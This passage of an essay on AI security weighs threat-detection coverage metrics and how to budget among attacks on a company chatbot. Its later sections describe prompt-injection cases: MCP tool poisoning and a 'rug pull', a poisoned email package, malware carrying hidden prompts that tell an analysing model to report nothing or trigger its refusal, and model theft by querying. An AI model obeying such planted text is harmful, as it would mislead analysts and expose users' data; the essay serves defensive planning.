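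Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read the descriptions of these techniques and found three reasons. Some techniques resemble normal activity so closely that a rule would mostly produce false alarms. Some take place outside the machines that the products monitor, for instance on social media. Others can be recognised only by someone who knows how the company works. Complete coverage was therefore an unrealistic goal for these products, however well ATT&CK documented the techniques.

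The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, in which intruders run malicious code through trusted Windows programs, while in each product at least a tenth of the techniques had only one rule. A simple count of covered techniques gives a technique with one rule the same weight as a technique with 142.

Virkud and colleagues then looked at 37 specific threats, such as a named piece of malware, that at least two of the rule collections they studied covered. Rules that detected the same behaviour sometimes had different but reasonable ATT&CK labels. The researchers concluded that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of what a product can detect. However, in a 2020 survey that the paper cites, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge the products they had installed.

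The products have changed since 2022, so these percentages are out of date, but more recent research has found similar problems. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on a study of 14,652 detections, which found that 47% needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined 3,110 rules from Sigma, a public collection that works with many products. About 11% named an ATT&CK tactic but no technique, and a further 34% named only the parent technique where more specific sub-techniques existed. An analyst who colours in a matrix from these labels will get only a rough idea of what the rules detect.

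MITRE has begun to measure how much of a technique a company's rules detect. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, gives the example of an intruder who schedules a task on a Windows machine so that a program runs later. The intruder can do this with PowerShell, with the command-line program schtasks.exe or by editing the Registry, Windows' central store of settings. Feffer calls each distinct way an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, implementation coverage is 2/8, even though the usual colour-coded chart would show the technique as green.

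Feffer adds two measures of quality. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal. A rule that matches a particular file name is not very robust, because the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal work. The two often conflict, since a signal that no attacker can avoid may also appear during routine maintenance.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Feffer works, applied these ideas to Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state. It concluded that high coverage of the group's techniques can hide gaps in the implementations covered and in the quality of the Windows detections. These gaps come from treating a technique as one thing that a company either detects or doesn't. A shortage of incidents doesn't explain them, since Volt Typhoon is well documented.

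Feffer's team also needed more than incidents to list the implementations. It combined ATT&CK's techniques and procedure examples with tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripts that each carry out one attack behaviour. So even for conventional intrusions, detection specialists use demonstrations to learn the different forms an attack can take. ATLAS's small number of incidents is therefore less of a disadvantage here than it seems. A team writing rules for prompt injection could learn more from twenty varied demonstrations than from one incident in which the victim kept poor logs, though it could not learn from the demonstrations which versions attackers prefer.

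### Dividing a budget among threats

To decide what to spend on defenses, a company needs to estimate how often an attack happens as well as how much harm it does. Raff and colleagues define a company's exposure to an attack as the probability of the attack multiplied by its cost. Intrusion records offer at least a starting point for estimating the probability. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that only 44 of 188 techniques were used by at least 10% of the adversaries it studied. The reporting biases affect this count too, but a company could reasonably consider those 44 first. ATLAS has too few incidents for a similar list.

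Suppose a team at the travel company is comparing three threats: the planted review, a poisoned add-on (a hostile update to the package that connects the chatbot to the company's email), and theft of the keys the company uses to pay for its language model. The team first ranks the threats by how quickly its testers could demonstrate them, then by expected yearly loss, which is the number of successful attacks per year times the loss from each. All the figures in this example are invented.

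| Threat | Days to demonstrate | Successful attacks per year | Loss per attack | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted review | 1 | 0.5 | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| Poisoned add-on | 5 | 0.1 | £150,000 | £15,000 |
| Stolen model keys | 10 | 0.5 | £80,000 | £40,000 |

Of the three problems, the planted review is the easiest to demonstrate but has the lowest expected loss, so a team that spent its money in order of ease of demonstration would address the smallest problem first.

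But the new order is only as reliable as the frequencies used to calculate it. If the team's evidence for the planted review is a demonstration, its estimate of one success every two years is little more than a guess. The next table varies that estimate and keeps the frequencies of the other two threats fixed.

| Successful planted reviews per year | Expected yearly loss | Position among the three threats |
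|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | £1,000 | Third |
| 0.5 | £10,000 | Third |
| 1 | £20,000 | Second |
| 5 | £100,000 | First |

The planted review ranks above the poisoned add-on if it succeeds more than 0.75 times a year, and above the stolen keys if it succeeds more than twice a year. The team could rely on the ranking if it had good reason to believe that the rate was between 0.3 and 0.7. But if it can only place the rate between 0.05 and 5, the planted review could rank first, second or third.

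The other frequencies are also uncertain. If each could be wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the order of two threats is certain to hold only when one expected loss is more than k² times the other. The expected loss from stolen keys is four times that from planted reviews, so their order holds as long as each estimate is wrong by less than a factor of 2. The expected loss from the poisoned add-on is only 1.5 times that from planted reviews, so errors of about 22% in each estimate could reverse their order.

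The team can make the ranking more robust by reducing the harm instead of measuring the frequency. Suppose it strips links from the chatbot's answers and hides booking references, which reduces the loss from a planted review to £500. This threat would then overtake the poisoned add-on only if more than 30 attacks succeeded a year. The demonstration was enough evidence to justify these repairs, and once they are made, the ranking depends much less on the unknown frequency.

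Even a correct ranking of threats doesn't show which defences are worth buying. On the original figures, a filter that costs £4,000 a year and stops half of the planted reviews would save £5,000 a year. A £30,000 system that stops half of the key thefts would save £20,000 a year. Only the filter would pay for itself, although it deals with the smallest threat. ATT&CK users also have to distinguish common attacks from preventable ones. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* notes that ATT&CK listed no mitigation for the Discovery techniques it highlights, in which intruders look around a system, for example by reading the machine's system information.

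The filter breaks even at 0.4 successful attacks a year, so the team only needs to judge whether the true figure is above or below that. This is easier than estimating a precise frequency but still hard, and reading a sample of conversations would not settle it. If experts read 3,000 of the year's million conversations and found no attacks, but would recognise only half of any that were there, the full million could still include nearly 2,000 attacks. The team would also know little about how many of those succeed.

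### What the maturity filter adds

For such an estimate, the maturity filter on the ATLAS website can show only whether MITRE has recorded any real use of a technique. If planted reviews were labeled Realized, the team would know that the frequency across all companies was above zero, but not whether to expect one success in twenty years or five a year. In the example, those two rates put the threat at opposite ends of the ranking.

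A team searching its old logs for signs of attack might reasonably start by filtering for Realized techniques, because attackers are known to have used them. But it would be wrong to filter its test plan that way, because its chatbot may be open to an attack that no criminal has tried. Testing for that attack would take the same effort as testing for a Realized one.

### Whether demonstrations foreshadow attacks

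Demonstrations would be better evidence for budget decisions if criminals regularly copied them. Two pairs of cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that criminals sometimes do something similar to what was demonstrated, though not necessarily the same thing.

The theft of email through the Postmark package became public in September 2025, nearly six months after Invariant demonstrated tool poisoning. In both cases, people had connected hostile software to their AI agents through MCP, and the attacker obtained the user's email. Invariant's researchers did this by misleading the model with a false rule in a tool's description. The Postmark thief instead added code to the program that secretly copied emails, while the model behaved as it should have.

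Another part of Invariant's warning came closer to the real attack. It described a "rug pull", in which a tool's operator waits until users have approved the tool and then changes it. The Postmark thief did much the same by publishing several harmless versions before the hostile one. Invariant acknowledged that this trick was already well known from ordinary software packages, so it was not specific to AI.

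The April demonstration was a good guide to where an attack might come from but not to how it would work, so a company that acted on it would have got mixed results in September. Showing users the full tool descriptions would not have exposed the theft, because the descriptions weren't the problem. Pinning the package to a version the company had already checked would have kept the hostile update out, at least until somebody approved it.

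The other pair concerns prompts hidden in malware. The unfinished Skynet program of June 2025 contained a prompt instructing any language model that examined it to report that it had found nothing. The prompt failed against both models in Check Point's test. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a later attempt, which the security company ESET found in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group responsible, UAC-0099, had added a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon to a script that downloaded further malware.

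UAC-0099 was apparently trying to make the model refuse to continue. Many language models are trained to refuse questions about such weapons, and a model that stops reading won't report the malware below. This is cleverer than Skynet's approach because it exploits a safety measure and doesn't need the model to obey false instructions. ESET's description of the comment's purpose isn't evidence that the comment stopped anyone's analysis.

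Others had tried this before UAC-0099. In June 2026 investigators found similar text about biological and nuclear weapons in a group of Python packages, some of them legitimate packages that attackers had altered. The security firm Socket thought the text could confuse "weak pipelines", meaning scanners that pass the beginning of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted.

Within about 15 months, the general idea had moved from an unknown author's half-finished program to an established group's operation. There is no sign that UAC-0099 had studied Skynet, and several people could easily have had the same idea once analysts began to use language models. The case also shows how the maturity labels can mislead. The comment, like Skynet's message, was an indirect prompt injection. MITRE still rated that technique only Demonstrated in July 2026, so a malware analyst who displayed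 only Realized techniques would have missed the relevant warning.

### How often attackers adopt published research

Pairs like these are weak evidence because they are chosen afterwards. ATLAS contains dozens of exercises, and attackers do many things, so anyone looking for resemblances will find some. The pairs above were chosen this way, which leaves out demonstrations that no similar attack followed.

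The share of new criminal methods that researchers demonstrated first is also easy to confuse with the share of demonstrations that criminals later adopt. In an invented example, researchers publish 100 demonstrations, and over the next three years criminals adopt 6 of them and use 2 other new methods. Demonstrations then preceded 75% of the new methods, which makes research look like an excellent early warning. But criminals adopted only 6% of the demonstrations, so a company that prepared for all 100 would have wasted most of its effort. A defender deciding whether to act on a new demonstration needs the 6% figure, but retrospective comparisons tend to draw attention to the 75%.

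To measure the lower figure, researchers would have to start with every demonstration published in a given year and decide in advance what counts as adoption. Requiring attackers to copy the exact method is much stricter than requiring them to attack the same kind of software, and the Postmark theft would meet only the looser requirement. Researchers would then have to follow all the demonstrations, including the unremarkable ones, for the same length of time. They would still undercount adoption because some attacks stay hidden.

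MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* justifies ATT&CK's use of new research by stating that such techniques are often in use quickly. This may be right for conventional intrusion, where researchers frequently publish working tools that criminals can download. But it is a general judgement and gives no rate that a defender could use in a budget. The use of gradients to fool AI models is at least one large counterexample. Academics have demonstrated it for years, but when Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public register of AI incidents, they found no attacker who had done it.

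The difference may be how much work is left for the attacker. A criminal needs mathematical skill and a good copy of a phishing detector to fool it with gradients, but can hide a sentence in a script just by typing it. If so, attackers should adopt easy prompt-based demonstrations sooner than mathematical ones, and how easy an attack is to demonstrate would be some guide to how often it is used after all. The UAC-0099 case fits this idea, but one case can't establish it. Ease also doesn't indicate whether the attacker gains anything.

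### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

The best argument for acting before incidents accumulate is that they may never appear in the record, because a prompt injection can leave little trace. Those that do appear may take a year or more to reach ATLAS, and a company that waits for them could become a victim in the meantime.

Repairs are also easier before many people depend on the flawed design. When Invariant published its warning, MCP use was growing rapidly, and Zapier alone reported millions of requests. Someone will later have to change every new tool and application that trusts tool descriptions, so waiting for a hundred thefts would have meant repairing a far larger system after the harm had occurred.

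Even Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, accept part of this argument. They expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacks on models will eventually become the easiest way in, and they recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans. They think governments, banks and successful suppliers whose models many other companies use need it sooner, because determined attackers have the most to gain from attacking them.

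The best argument for waiting is that defenders have limited money, and demonstrations are a poor guide to how to spend it. Researchers often work under better conditions than criminals do. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks on image models succeeded every time when the attackers knew everything about the model, but at most 33% of the time when their knowledge was imperfect. They also observe that criminals mostly attack hospitals with ransomware, because fooling a hospital's models would take more effort for less reward. A hospital that spent its security budget on protecting those models would neglect ransomware, the more likely attack.

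While it waits, a company can still take the measures Raff and colleagues recommend, which work against many attacks and don't require a special model. It can make users register before they query a model, so that anonymous attackers can't test thousands of inputs. It can add ordinary rules around the model, or have a person check new training data before the model learns from it, which might have protected Tay. Most of the ATLAS incidents described earlier resulted from stolen credentials or unchecked software, and protection against those is useful whether or not attackers target the model itself.

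These arguments mostly apply to different defences. The case for acting early is strongest for cheap repairs to widely used software, and the case for waiting is strongest for expensive defences against a single kind of attack. The hard decisions are about measures in between, such as a prompt filter that costs a noticeable amount and sometimes blocks innocent customers. For those, a company has to estimate for itself how often the attack happens and admit how uncertain that estimate is.

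The case for waiting can also weaken as a system becomes more valuable to attack. In 2023 Raff and colleagues considered it unrealistic that anyone would steal a model by querying it, because building one would be easier. They pointed out that volunteers had reproduced much of an OpenAI language model and released it free within about a year. In 2026 Anthropic accused three laboratories of copying Claude by querying it. If the accusation is right, the earlier judgement failed because the models had become much more valuable, not because the attack had become easier to demonstrate. A company that decides to wait should therefore reconsider whenever its system gains access to something worth stealing. The travel company might safely postpone an expensive defence while its chatbot only recommends hotels, but not once the chatbot can issue refunds.
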